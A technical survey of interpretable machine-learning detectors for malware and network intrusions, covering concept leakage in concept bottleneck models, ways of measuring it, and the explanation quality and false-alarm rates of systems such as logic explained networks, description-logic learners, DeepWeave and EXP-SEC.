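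This kind of correction is called an intervention. It fixes one verdict, but the encoder will probably make the same mistake on the tool's next version. DREAM, a system for handling new families in malware classification, feeds analysts' corrections back into training. An intervention also requires the analyst to know the concept's true value, which may be unclear when the score is near zero. Knab and colleagues point out that such a score may mean weak evidence for the concept, evidence against it, or no information at all. For example, a program that encrypted nothing during a two-minute test run may have been waiting to do so later.

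### Three ways to train the two parts

The training procedure decides what the encoder has an incentive to put into its scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out three procedures that go back to Koh and colleagues. Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$g^*,f^*=\arg\min_{g,f}\big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x),c)+\mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)),y)\big]$$

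The loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures errors on the concept annotations $c$, and $\mathcal{L}_y$ measures errors on the label $y$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts. If $\lambda$ is zero, training ignores the concept annotations, and the result is an ordinary network with arbitrary concept names attached to its middle layer.

| Training | The encoder learns from | The head learns from | Main weakness |
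|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept annotations | true concept values | The head has never seen the encoder's errors |
| Sequential | concept annotations | the finished encoder's scores | The head can exploit quirks of the scores |
| Joint | concept annotations and labels | the encoder's scores during training | The encoder can write label information into the scores |

Knab and colleagues report that joint and sequential training are both common, and that sequential training can reduce leakage. Parisini and colleagues, however, cite earlier work which found that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

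### Two families and one misleading score

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common families of password stealers. Family A emails the passwords to the attacker, while family B uploads them to a web server. No concept in the list covers this difference. Neither family encrypts files, and the true values of all other concepts are the same for both, so a head that received the true values could only guess the family.

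But the encoder's input is the whole program, including the code for mail or web access. Under joint training, the encoder learns to give "encrypts user files" a score of 0.10 for family A and 0.20 for family B. The head learns $z=40(\hat{c}-0.15)$, where a positive $z$ means family B.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of "encrypts user files" | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder's score | 0.10 | 0.20 |
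| Probability of family B | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Probability of family B after an expert sets the score to 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The model now identifies the right family every time, but its explanation is false. The explanation relies on family B's higher score for encrypting files, although neither family encrypts any. Developers usually check the scores by rounding them at 0.5 and comparing them with the annotations, but this does not reveal the problem because every rounded score is correct.

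Now an expert looks at a sample from family B, sees a score of 0.20 for a behaviour the program certainly lacks, and sets the score to 0. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model switch from the right answer to the wrong one, with 99.8% confidence. If experts corrected every sample this way, the model would always answer "family A" and its accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%.

Training produces this gap between the families' scores because it lowers the total loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, raising family B's score from 0.10 to 0.20 adds about 0.06 to the average concept loss but reduces the label loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.13. The total loss therefore falls for any $\lambda$ below about 9.6. A larger $\lambda$ only makes the gap smaller. Scores of 0.10 and 0.11 with a steeper head separate the families just as well, and they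 lower the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 100.

A similar gap can arise in sequential training, even though the encoder is not trained on family labels. Ransomware often contacts web servers, so an encoder that learns "encrypts user files" from annotated programs may also learn to treat web code as weak evidence for that concept. The head, which is trained afterward, can then use the existing gap to predict the family.

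Leakage may also help attackers. Parisini and colleagues cite work in which leakage made it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's prediction. This matters more for a malware detector than for the bird classifiers used in most of this research.

### Measuring leakage

The leakage tests in this section used photographs, computer-drawn shapes and one synthetic table of numbers. None used malware or network traffic. This is typical of the field; more than 80% of the papers in Knab and colleagues' survey used only images.

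Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another, in bits. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ compares what the learned score tells about the label with what the true concept value tells:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;\,y)-I(c_i;\,y)}{H(y)}\right\}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the two password stealers, the leakage is 1 because the learned score fully identifies the family, while the true value gives no information about it. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares pairs of concepts in the same way. It detects, for example, when the score for "deletes backup copies" has become a copy of the score for "encrypts user files".

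The team checked both measures against interventions. They replaced all predicted concepts with the true values, recorded the accuracy of the model's own head, and subtracted it from the accuracy of a fresh head trained on true values. A large difference means that the model's head had learned to rely on something other than the concepts. The table shows pairs of models that are similar by ordinary standards. "Soft" scores are probabilities, and "logit" scores are the unbounded numbers from which a network computes probabilities.

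| Dataset | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost to leakage after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (synthetic table) | soft, λ = 5 / logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 / 0.995 | 0.990 / 0.991 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| dSprites (drawn shapes) | logit, λ = 5 / logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.965 / 0.965 | 0.000 / 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | soft, λ = 0.1 / soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.674 |

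The last row is the most alarming because both models predict every concept and label correctly, yet one loses 67 percentage points when it receives the true concept values. A buyer comparing them on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either.

Concepts-task leakage correlated significantly with this loss in all eight versions of five datasets, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The datasets included 11,788 bird photographs and 6,498 images of skin lesions. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse. Its correlation with the loss was −0.06 on the skin lesions, and the score was well above zero even for models built so that they cannot leak.

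However, this measure can miss leakage. For the password stealers, a fresh head trained on the true values and the model's own head after correction both score 50%, so the difference is zero even though the leakage is complete. Parisini and colleagues warn more generally that although poor performance after interventions proves leakage, good performance does not rule it out.

The same study found that weak concept supervision was one cause of leakage, as the constructed case would suggest. Leakage never fell to zero, however high the team set $\lambda$. Training began to suffer when $\lambda$ exceeded roughly 10, and only three of five runs on the synthetic table then reached 90% label accuracy. Logit scores leaked more than probabilities because they can carry more extra information about a yes-or-no concept.

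Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is a problem because designers choose linear heads to make the model readable. Suppose a file is suspicious if its name or its content, but not both, is that of a picture. No linear formula on those two concepts can express this mismatch, but the encoder can convey it by distorting the concept scores. The readable head then shows weights for scores that no longer match their concept names.

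### Swapping the heads

If "encrypts user files" means the same thing in two separately trained models, the encoder of one should work with the head of the other. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) uses this as a test. A second training run on the password stealers might give family A the higher score and learn a head with the opposite sign. Both models would classify correctly, but combining the encoder of one with the head of the other would give the wrong answer every time.

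They used joint training for five models at each setting, on drawings that each showed one shape, with varying form, colour, size and position. There were ten concepts and five classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concept predictions that match the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
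| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest setting, the concepts have lost their meaning. Each drawing has exactly four of the ten concepts, so an encoder that always answered "absent" would match 60% of the annotations, more than the trained encoder did. Measuring accuracy with the model's own head does not reveal this loss. The swapped results also varied widely between pairs (a standard deviation of 24.5 points at the lowest setting) because a few encoders and heads happened to be compatible.

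On bird photographs with $\lambda=1$, the swap reduced accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. This shows that the models share a code, but the code could still be wrong because all five learned from the same photographs. If wings always appear against a blue sky, as in an example from the paper, every encoder may learn to treat the sky as evidence for wings, and swapping them will still barely reduce accuracy. Malware encoders that had all learned to treat web code as a sign of encryption would also pass the test. A developer who relies on this test should also try the encoders on data from another source.

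Good averages can also hide failures on single inputs. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model classified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Over the whole test set, predictions were less often correct when disagreement about the label was greater (a correlation of about −0.46). For a SOC analyst with one alert to close, such disagreement would be a more useful warning than any score for the whole model, although it requires running five encoders instead of one.

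As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one encoder with five heads at once and hide a random fifth of the concept scores from each head, so that a private code between the encoder and one head is no longer useful. At $\lambda=0.1$, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 50.5% but reduced accuracy on the birds to 69.2%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 helped far more than either measure.

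### Side channels around the concepts

If a concept list is too short for the task, some designers add an explicit side channel for the missing information, a second set of unnamed numbers $\hat{z}$ that the model computes from the input. The head uses both, $\hat{y}=f(\hat{c},\hat{z})$, and accuracy usually rises to about that of an ordinary network. An analyst who reads the concept scores then sees only part of what the model used.

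Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, ask how large that part is. They run the model twice on each input. The first run is normal and gives the prediction $y_x$. In the second, they replace the side channel's output with something that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, and obtain $\bar{y}_x$. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs $x$ in a dataset $D$ for which the two agree:

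$$\mathrm{SIS}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[y_x=\bar{y}_x]$$

They tested several designs on photographs of celebrities (CelebA), with facial attributes as the concepts, and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. These models relied on the side channel even where the concepts contained everything the task needed and the head was flexible enough to use it.

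Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs made the models depend much more on the concepts. One linear model on the face data lost little accuracy, scoring 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted many of that model's largest weights for the label "young" from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. When the task was adding digits, however, linear models were accurate only if they depended entirely on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate.

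A security team using this score should also look at the malicious cases separately. If 10 of 1,000 programs are malicious and a detector recognises those 10 only through its side channel, it calls every program benign without the channel. Its predictions with and without the channel still agree on 990 programs, so the score is 0.99, although none of its alarms came from the concepts. Debot and Marra encountered a milder form of this problem in their digit task and modified their measures because of the task's imbalance.

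Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single score. The head predicts the label from these lists, so the side channel is hidden inside the concepts. Parisini and colleagues argue that such models leak by design. Their best evidence comes from an earlier experiment on the bird photographs, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged, so the predictions can hardly have depended on the named concepts. Interventions do not expose the leakage, because these models are trained with interventions and may respond well to corrections while leaking heavily.

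### What the remedies cost

Binary concept values are the most direct remedy. If the model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before the head sees it, both password stealers get 0 on "encrypts user files". This removes the gap between their scores, and with it the model's ability to distinguish the two families. Parisini and colleagues measured the best possible accuracy for heads trained on the true values of a short list of concepts. It was 83.6% with 22 of 112 bird attributes and 84.0% with 10 of 18 skin attributes, compared with almost 100% for the full lists. Rounding also discards information about uncertainty, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. An analyst deciding whether to escalate may want that information, so the interface could show the original score next to the rounded one.

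Rounding works best together with independent training. A head trained on true values never receives inputs that differ as 0.10 and 0.20 do, so it does not learn to use that difference. Under joint training, an encoder could still assign family B a false 1, but comparing its output with the annotations would reveal the error. The drawback of independent training is that the head is not exposed to the encoder's mistakes until the model is in use. Independent training also requires concept annotations to train both parts. Many recent image models take these annotations from large pretrained models instead of people, which Knab and colleagues think may just replace one assumption with another.

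A larger concept set removes the cause of leakage in cases like the password stealers. With "sends data by mail" and "uploads data to a web server" on the list, the model can separate the families by the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads, from linear to very flexible, on the true concept values before building the model. If only the flexible ones succeed, the linear head is too simple. If all of them fail, the list is probably incomplete, and Parisini and colleagues would give up on a concept-based model for that task and dataset unless they could get more annotated concepts. This is good advice for malware too, and the test takes little extra work once the annotations exist. But every added concept needs annotation, and new attack techniques will keep making the list incomplete. Long lists also take longer to read, which matters in an SOC.

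None of these measures lets a user see what the encoder uses as evidence for a concept. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) address this by tying concepts to stored examples. Their model cuts an image into parts, compares each part with a limited set of learned prototypes, and assigns the part the concepts of the most similar prototype. The head then computes the label from yes-or-no values for these concepts, which guards against leakage through small differences in the scores.

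A "concept alignment table" defines each concept explicitly by showing each prototype's picture next to its concepts. If two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first or the second". To keep the pictures faithful to the prototypes, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real image part halfway through training. It also recomputes each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the representation can contain only information that is in the picture.

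A user who finds a wrong table entry can correct it once for all future inputs, whereas an intervention on an ordinary bottleneck must be repeated for every image with the same error. To test this, the team trained models on coloured digits with partly wrong concept annotations. Correcting the wrong table entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the faulty prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

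On birds, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck (63.4% and 63.6%). On faces, it was slightly less accurate, with concept accuracy of 78.5% instead of 81.3% and label accuracy of 83.0% instead of 84.0%. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but makes the table longer to check. The results depend partly on how well the first step divides the image. Correcting one concept can also wrongly change others that share its prototypes.

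Applying the idea to malware would increase both burdens. A prototype might be a function that encrypts files, and an expert needs much longer to judge a page of machine code than a picture of blond hair. Even for images, the evidence Colamonaco and colleagues give that people can check the concepts is sample rows from the tables. This gap in evidence is common. Knab and colleagues found few user studies of concept bottleneck models, and most of those tested whether the concept names made sense to people, not whether people could use the explanations to make decisions or find faults in the model.

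## Malware and intrusion detectors that explain themselves in named behaviours

A concept model for malware needs a list of behaviours and a record of which ones each program in the training data has. Someone has to read the code or run the program to make that record, and two experts may describe the result in different words. Several recent detectors avoid this work. Their explanations use readable terms, but many of these describe a file or a network flow rather than an attacker's actions.

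### Vocabularies for behaviour

MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do during an intrusion. Its tactics are goals, such as "Exfiltration", and its techniques are ways to reach them, such as "Data Encrypted for Impact" for ransomware that encrypts user files and "Inhibit System Recovery" for deleting backup copies. ATT&CK also separates malware that communicates by mail from malware that uses web protocols. This distinction would have supplied the missing concept for the two families of password stealers. But much of the catalogue concerns the human attacker, and a single program shows only a few of the techniques.

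The Malware Behavior Catalog is narrower and serves malware analysts. It lists what malicious code does, down to "micro-behaviors" such as creating a file. A label at this level has a clear meaning, but it is weak evidence of malice because text editors create files too.

An ontology is a vocabulary with formal relations between its terms, so software can infer, for example, that a program which deletes a file also handles files. *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, by Homola, Anthony and colleagues, describes the PE Malware Ontology for Windows programs. It has 195 classes, of which 139 are actions from MAEC, an older standard vocabulary for malware. Other classes describe features of the file itself, such as a section (a block of code or data) with high entropy, meaning its bytes look random, as compressed or encrypted bytes do.

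The ontology's datasets derive a program's "actions" from the list of system functions it imports. A program that imports the function for writing files therefore has the action "WriteToFile" even if it never calls that function.

### Where behaviour labels come from

Security companies publish reports on malware families, often with a list of ATT&CK techniques. One report can label thousands of samples with little effort, but it describes the family, and individual samples may lack some of the behaviours. Analysts can label each sample separately by running it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. This misses any behaviour that nothing triggered during the run, for instance because the program was waiting for a date or a reply from its server. Rules that match patterns in code can label a program without running it. The open-source tool capa, for example, links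 its matches to ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog. Such rules fail on packed code, and they also match code that the program never executes.

Suppose a ransomware family has 100 samples, and 80 of them delete backup copies when they run for long enough on a real machine. The sources might then give these labels for "deletes backup copies" (all the numbers are constructed):

| Source of the label | Samples with the label | Wrongly labelled | Missed | Reason for the errors |
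|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the family | 100 | 20 | 0 | Early versions lack the behaviour |
| Two-minute sandbox run | 55 | 0 | 25 | These samples wait or detect the sandbox |
| Rules over code | 55 | 5 | 30 | Packing hides code; some code never runs |

These labelling errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out. If every sample of a family has the same labels, an encoder can predict them all by recognising the family, without learning what a behaviour such as deleting a backup looks like. This matters for DREAM, which assigns behaviour labels by family. With sandbox labels, the samples whose behaviour was missed share code for delaying execution or detecting a sandbox, and an encoder may learn to treat that code as evidence against the behaviour. A careful team would record a behaviour that did not appear in the sandbox as unknown rather than absent, and have an expert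 check some labels by hand.

Most of the malware work below uses EMBER, a public collection of descriptions of 1.1 million Windows programs. The descriptions come from static analysis, which inspects a program without running it. Homola and colleagues note that suitable datasets from sandbox runs are not yet as readily available.

### Logic explained networks

A logic explained network takes yes-or-no properties as input and explains its predictions with logical formulas. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to the 800,000 labelled programs in EMBER, half of them malicious. Properties such as "is a DLL" (a library that other programs load) and "has a digital signature" come from a binary version of the dataset related to the ontology.

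Training pushes the network to rely on few inputs. For one program $x$, the explanation joins the relevant properties with "and", and for a whole class it joins the useful local explanations with "or":

$$\phi_{\text{local}}(x)=\bigwedge_{j\in A}(\lnot)\,x_j,\qquad \phi_{\text{global}}=\bigvee_{\phi\in B}\phi$$

Here $A$ is the set of relevant properties, $\lnot$ marks a property the program lacks, and $B$ is the set of local explanations the method keeps.

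The choice of $B$ affects false alarms. The standard method ranks local explanations by their accuracy when used alone, which favours broad rules. Suppose that, on balanced data, "high entropy and no signature" detects 40% of malware and 96% of its alarms are correct, while "no debug information" detects 85% of malware but only 70% of its alarms are correct. The broad rule is more accurate, at 74% against 69%, but it flags 36% of benign programs, while the narrow rule flags 1.7%.

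Anthony and colleagues therefore use the network's own precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) as the starting threshold and keep only local explanations that are at least as precise. The resulting formula may miss too much malware, so they then lower and raise the threshold in small steps for as long as accuracy improves.

With 1,000 properties, the network reached 92.3% accuracy and a false positive rate of 6.52%. The best complete result that Anthony and colleagues cite for an opaque deep network, from another study, is 95% accuracy and a 4.78% false positive rate. With only ten properties, an explanation is easy to survey, but the false positive rate rises to 24.49%. Using every property also made the network worse, with a false positive rate of 11.79%. Anthony and colleagues suspect that turning numbers into yes-or-no properties added noise.

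Using logic itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. An ordinary network that Homola and colleagues trained on the same kind of properties reached 91.3% accuracy with 7,000 false alarms per 100,000, and a decision tree with 200 properties reached 91.6% with 9,100. They attribute part of the accuracy of opaque models to inputs such as byte histograms, which they left out because an analyst cannot read them. If they are right, the loss comes mainly from restricting the model to readable inputs.

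To test the explanations, Anthony and colleagues measured how often the global formula and the network gave the same verdict, which they call fidelity. The new selection method had higher fidelity than the standard one and gave simpler formulas. But the test used 25,000 programs and networks with 5 to 30 properties, so it does not show how well a formula matches the 1,000-property network. Agreement is also weaker evidence than an intervention, because two rules can flag the same files for different reasons, for instance if nearly all the unsigned programs in the data are also packed.

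A cybersecurity expert commented on four of the local rules and found all of them meaningful. One rule described a non-DLL file with a high-entropy section and no debug information, which the expert read as a sign of packed malware. Packing is not part of the rule itself; the expert inferred it, and it doesn't prove that a file is malicious. Another rule combined missing debug information with a section that is both writable and executable. The expert connected this with self-injection, in which a program writes new code into memory and runs it. That suspicion is reasonable, but the rule would also apply to a program that has such a section for another purpose.

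### Description-logic learners

Description logics are formal languages for defining classes by their properties. Learners for these languages do "concept learning" in the logician's sense, which means they learn a formula from examples. Here the positive examples are malicious programs, and the learner uses no neural network. The formula is itself the classifier, so the explanation is completely faithful unless someone shortens it for display.

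In *On the Prospects of EL and ELU Concept Learners*, Demovič, Švec and colleagues compared six learners on parts of EMBER described with the PE Malware Ontology. OCEL, the most accurate, starts from a formula that fits every program and adds conditions step by step. SPELL instead uses a fast logic solver to look for any small formula that fits, then allows larger ones. Each run had two hours on an 18-core processor.

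OCEL and ELTL both produced too many false alarms to be usable in a SOC. On 1,000 randomly chosen programs, OCEL reached 75% accuracy with a false positive rate of 22%. On 10,000, its accuracy fell to 72% and its false positive rate rose to 31%. ELTL, which uses a simpler language, found 93% of malware in both sets but flagged around 60% of benign programs.

The learners did better on a single family, the ransomware WannaCry, with 5,000 malicious samples and 15,000 benign programs. OCEL found 76% of the malicious samples, and its false positive rate rounded to zero. Its accuracy was 94%, but calling every program benign would score 75%. Homola and colleagues report a similar gain when they learned separate formulas for five families and joined them with "or". With OCEL, the combined formula gave 240 false alarms per 100,000 and an F1 of 91%. The approach requires labelled samples of each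 family, so it offers little protection against a new one.

The WannaCry formulas show how readable terms can fail to describe an attack. The learner CELOE found:

$$(\exists\,\text{has\_action.CreateFile})\sqcap(\exists\,\text{has\_file\_feature.PathStrings})$$

The formula flags any program that can create files and contains text that looks like file paths. Many harmless programs meet both conditions, and the formula flags 17% of benign programs. Demovič and colleagues highlight its high F1 of 0.86, but its precision of 0.62 and recall of 0.83 give an F1 of about 0.71. The published value is the same as OCEL's and may be a copying error.

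The learner DELTL produced a formula closer to a behaviour, since it includes creating and starting a Windows service. WannaCry installs itself as a service, so a malware analyst could check this. But the formula matched only 24% of the samples. None of the formulas that Demovič and colleagues print mentions encrypting files or spreading to other machines, the two behaviours WannaCry is known for.

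A short formula can also reveal little about a program's behaviour. Homola and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires at least three writable sections with non-standard names. An analyst can verify this in seconds and still not know what the program does. The malware experts they consulted found many of the learned explanations rather simple and less insightful than they had hoped. The experts were more positive about formulas that replace fixed yes-or-no thresholds with learned ranges, such as "very few imports".

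Even specialists can misread such formulas. Homola and colleagues describe one rule as involving a writable and executable section, but the formula they print contains no such condition.

In a separate comparison on 5,000 programs, Anthony and colleagues measured 87% accuracy for a logic explained network and at most 72% for the description-logic learners. They state that their network did best on every measure, but one setting of the learner PARCEL had a false positive rate of 3%, compared with the network's 13%, though it detected only 29% of the malware. That setting may still be more useful to an SOC that already has a broad detector and wants a second one whose alarms it can trust.

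### A firmware network whose concepts have no names

Self-explaining neural networks learn their own concepts, so nobody has to label any. Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used one to classify firmware, the built-in software of connected devices. They took the first 1,024 bytes of each file, turned every byte into a grey pixel and arranged the pixels in a square of 32 by 32. The network computes eight concept values $c_k(x)$ and, for each class $y$, a weight $\theta_{y,k}(x)$ for each concept. The score for a class is the weighted sum:

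$$f_y(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{8}\theta_{y,k}(x)\,c_k(x)$$

The explanation is the list of the eight products, so the model is explainable by design in the strict sense. But the concepts are numbered, unnamed units, and Georgiades and colleagues concede that byte pictures are hard to interpret by eye. The first kilobyte of a file is mostly its header and early content, so the picture probably omits the code for many behaviours.

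The network's reported accuracy of 99.38% is about 1.5 percentage points higher than it would score by labelling every file benign, since 97.91% of the 38,887 files are benign. The rest are 711 malware files and 103 "hackware" files, meaning security tools that may have legitimate uses. The network misclassified around 60 of the roughly 9,700 test files. The paper gives no false positive rate, but it would be about 630 per 100,000 benign files if all 60 errors were false alarms. If they were all missed threats, the network would have overlooked almost 30% of the roughly 204 malware and hackware files in the test set.

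To test the explanations, the team removed concepts and reran the rest of the model. Accuracy fell to 7.92% when they removed the concept that contributed most to each verdict. It was 98.29% when they removed the least important concept, and 98.20% when they kept only the top one. The explanations therefore identify the units that drive the output. However, each verdict seems to depend almost entirely on a single unit, and the explanations don't tell a malware analyst what that unit represents.

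The team then made small changes to the pixels to cause errors. The strongest attacks reduced accuracy to about 3%, but the explanations before and after them had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Stability is normally desirable in an explanation, but here it means an analyst would see nearly the same explanation with a wrong verdict as with the right one.

A constructed example with two concepts shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are (3, 1) for "benign" and (2, 1.9) for "malware". Concept values of (1, 1) give scores of 4.0 and 3.9, so the file counts as benign. If an attack changes the values to (0.9, 1.05), the scores become 3.75 and 3.80 and the file counts as malware, although the two sets of concept values have a cosine similarity of 0.997. An interface for analysts should therefore show both the concepts and how close the class scores are.

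An ordinary network of similar size kept 46% accuracy under one of the attacks that reduced the self-explaining network's accuracy to 3%. The ordinary network's internal features were just as stable, so the stability has little to do with the self-explaining design. The attacks altered pixels, and the resulting images may not correspond to firmware that still works.

### DeepWeave and rules over network traffic

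*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with logical rules to detect network attacks. It has versions for single packets, whole flows, and both together. The flow version uses 79 measurements, such as packet rates and the number of SYN packets, which computers send to open a connection.

The rules come from labelled traffic. For each type of attack, the system looks for features whose values differ from those in benign traffic, and turns them into conditions such as "the packet rate is above the 99.5th percentile of benign traffic". It joins up to three conditions with "and", tests the rules on separate data and gives each surviving rule a role:

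- A *sufficient* rule has a precision of at least 90% and a false positive rate of at most 1.5%.
- A *helper* rule covers at least 35% of an attack's traffic and has a false positive rate of at most 5%.
- A *disqualifier* points reliably to a different class and so counts against this one.

Saad and colleagues then manually removed rules that reflected how the dataset was recorded. Percentiles have an advantage over fixed thresholds because, when the system moves to a busier network, "unusually high" keeps its meaning and only the number has to change.

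Conditions are gradual, so a value just under the threshold still counts a little. With threshold $\tau$ and steepness $\kappa$, a measured value $v$ satisfies the condition to the degree

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(v-\tau)}}$$

A SYN flood exhausts a server with connection requests that the attacker never completes. If the threshold is 200 SYN packets a second, the steepness is 0.05 and the measured rate is 255, the condition that the rate exceeds the threshold holds to a degree of 0.94. If "repeated incomplete handshakes" holds to 0.88, the neural network gives "SYN flood" a probability of 0.90, and the system requires all three and treats them as independent, the result is about 0.74. The explanation is the list of these conditions and their values, which Saad and colleagues call a proof.

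The policies differ in how they combine the rules with the network's verdict. Under Guarded, an attack verdict needs the network and at least one sufficient or helper rule for the same attack. Anchored also allows a sufficient rule to raise an alarm alone. Deferred uses the rules only when the network is undecided, so an analyst who asks about a confident verdict gets no rule. Guarded provides a rule for every attack verdict, but each proof still depends partly on the neural network's unexplained verdict.

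With 50 labelled flows per attack class, Guarded reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over all classes) of 0.849, compared with 0.595 for the same network without rules. It raised 1,100 false alarms per 100,000 benign flows, down from 7,100 without rules. With 5,000 flows per class, Guarded scored 0.921 with 700 false alarms per 100,000 benign flows, while the network without rules scored 0.789 with 1,300. At 10,000 flows per class, a method based on decision trees overtook Guarded with a score of 0.936.

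The comparison at 50 flows favours DeepWeave, as Saad and colleagues acknowledge, because its rules came from a much larger pool of labelled traffic that the plain network never saw. The comparison is relevant to an organisation with old labelled data and few new labels, but it does not show that 50 examples are enough without earlier labelled data.

The tests of the explanations also favour DeepWeave more than they first appear to, because they compare two models as much as two kinds of explanation. Removing the top condition of a proof left the predicted class with 13% of its probability, while removing the top feature from an Integrated Gradients or SHAP explanation of the plain network left 90% or 91%. This is good evidence that DeepWeave depends on the conditions it shows, but any model that joins its conditions with "and" will react this way. In the example above, setting the SYN rate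 to zero takes the product from 0.74 to almost nothing, whatever the neural network contributes. The plain network can draw on many overlapping features, so removing one changes little even if the attribution ranked it correctly.

The same caution applies to stability. Over five training runs, DeepWeave's winning rule stayed the same for 96.4% of inputs, while the top feature stayed the same for 24.3% with Integrated Gradients and 18.8% with SHAP. If these runs shared one fixed set of rules, as the accuracy experiments did, much of DeepWeave's agreement came from those rules, whereas the plain networks had to learn everything from scratch each time.

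Only some of the rules describe behaviours. "Repeated incomplete handshakes" has a clear meaning to a SOC analyst, although the 79 flow features contain no such count, so the name presumably summarises other measurements. A mined condition on the spread of backward packet lengths would be equally valid in the system but would tell the analyst little. The features also include the source port, which Nadeem and colleagues had found to be a laboratory artifact in their botnet data. The rules point to attack classes in the dataset rather than to ATT&CK techniques. An analyst can connect a SYN flood with the technique "Endpoint Denial of Service", but that connection is an interpretation and is not used to compute the verdict.

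### EXP-SEC and the translation into analysts' terms

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) describes EXP-SEC, a post-hoc method for existing intrusion detectors that leaves their accuracy and false alarms unchanged. EXP-SEC first isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. It then scores features and groups of features, which may overlap and differ in importance. A separate final module translates the scores into explanations in the terms of a security operations centre.

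Kumar and Thing compare EXP-SEC with xNIDS, an earlier explanation method for network detectors that accounts for dependencies between features. EXP-SEC did better on measures for groups and overlaps, and about the same on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability.

These measures evaluate the scores, not the wording that the analyst reads. Many SYN packets with few completed connections can indicate either a flood or a port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another to see which are open. The scores could correctly identify the SYN count as decisive while the mapping attaches the wrong name to the behaviour. To test the mapping, researchers would need to take alerts with known causes and check whether the sentence changes when the cause does.

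### The systems compared

The table shows one main setting for each system. The accuracy figures come from different data and are not a ranking.

| System | Input | Unit of explanation | Security meaning | Performance | False alarms per 100,000 benign files or flows | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network, Anthony and colleagues | 1,000 yes-or-no properties of Windows files | Combination of properties | Mostly indirect; an expert infers the behaviour | 92.3% accuracy | 6,520 | Agreement with smaller networks |
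| OCEL on random malware, Demovič and colleagues | Ontology terms for 10,000 files | One formula | Partial; "actions" are imported functions | 72% accuracy | 31,000 | Not needed, as the formula is the classifier |
| OCEL on WannaCry, Demovič and colleagues | Ontology terms for 20,000 files | One formula | Partial, as above | 94% accuracy | Below 500 | Not needed |
| Firmware network, Georgiades and colleagues | First 1,024 bytes as a picture | Eight learned units | None established | 99.4% accuracy | Not reported; at most about 630 | Removal of units |
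| DeepWeave (Guarded), Saad and colleagues | 79 flow features, 5,000 flows per attack class | Rule plus a neural verdict | Clear for some conditions only | Macro-F1 0.921 | 700 | Removal of conditions; repeated training |
| EXP-SEC, Kumar and Thing | Alerts from an existing detector | Feature groups in analysts' terms | Intended; depends on the mapping | That of the detector | That of the detector | Measures for features and groups |

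None of these systems learned from behaviour labels taken from reports or sandbox runs, so they avoid the errors in those sources but have no direct evidence of what a program did.

This matters most for false alarms, which will outnumber correct ones in practice. EMBER is half malware, whereas an organisation may see one malicious file in a thousand. Among 100,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, the logic explained network would find about 91 of the malicious files and raise 6,520 false alarms, so only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct. An analyst who opens a false alarm may read that the file has a high-entropy section and no signature. Both statements will be true, but they won't help the analyst close the alert. An explanation such as "encrypts user files" would give the analyst a claim to check in the code and, if it were false, a reason to clear the file.

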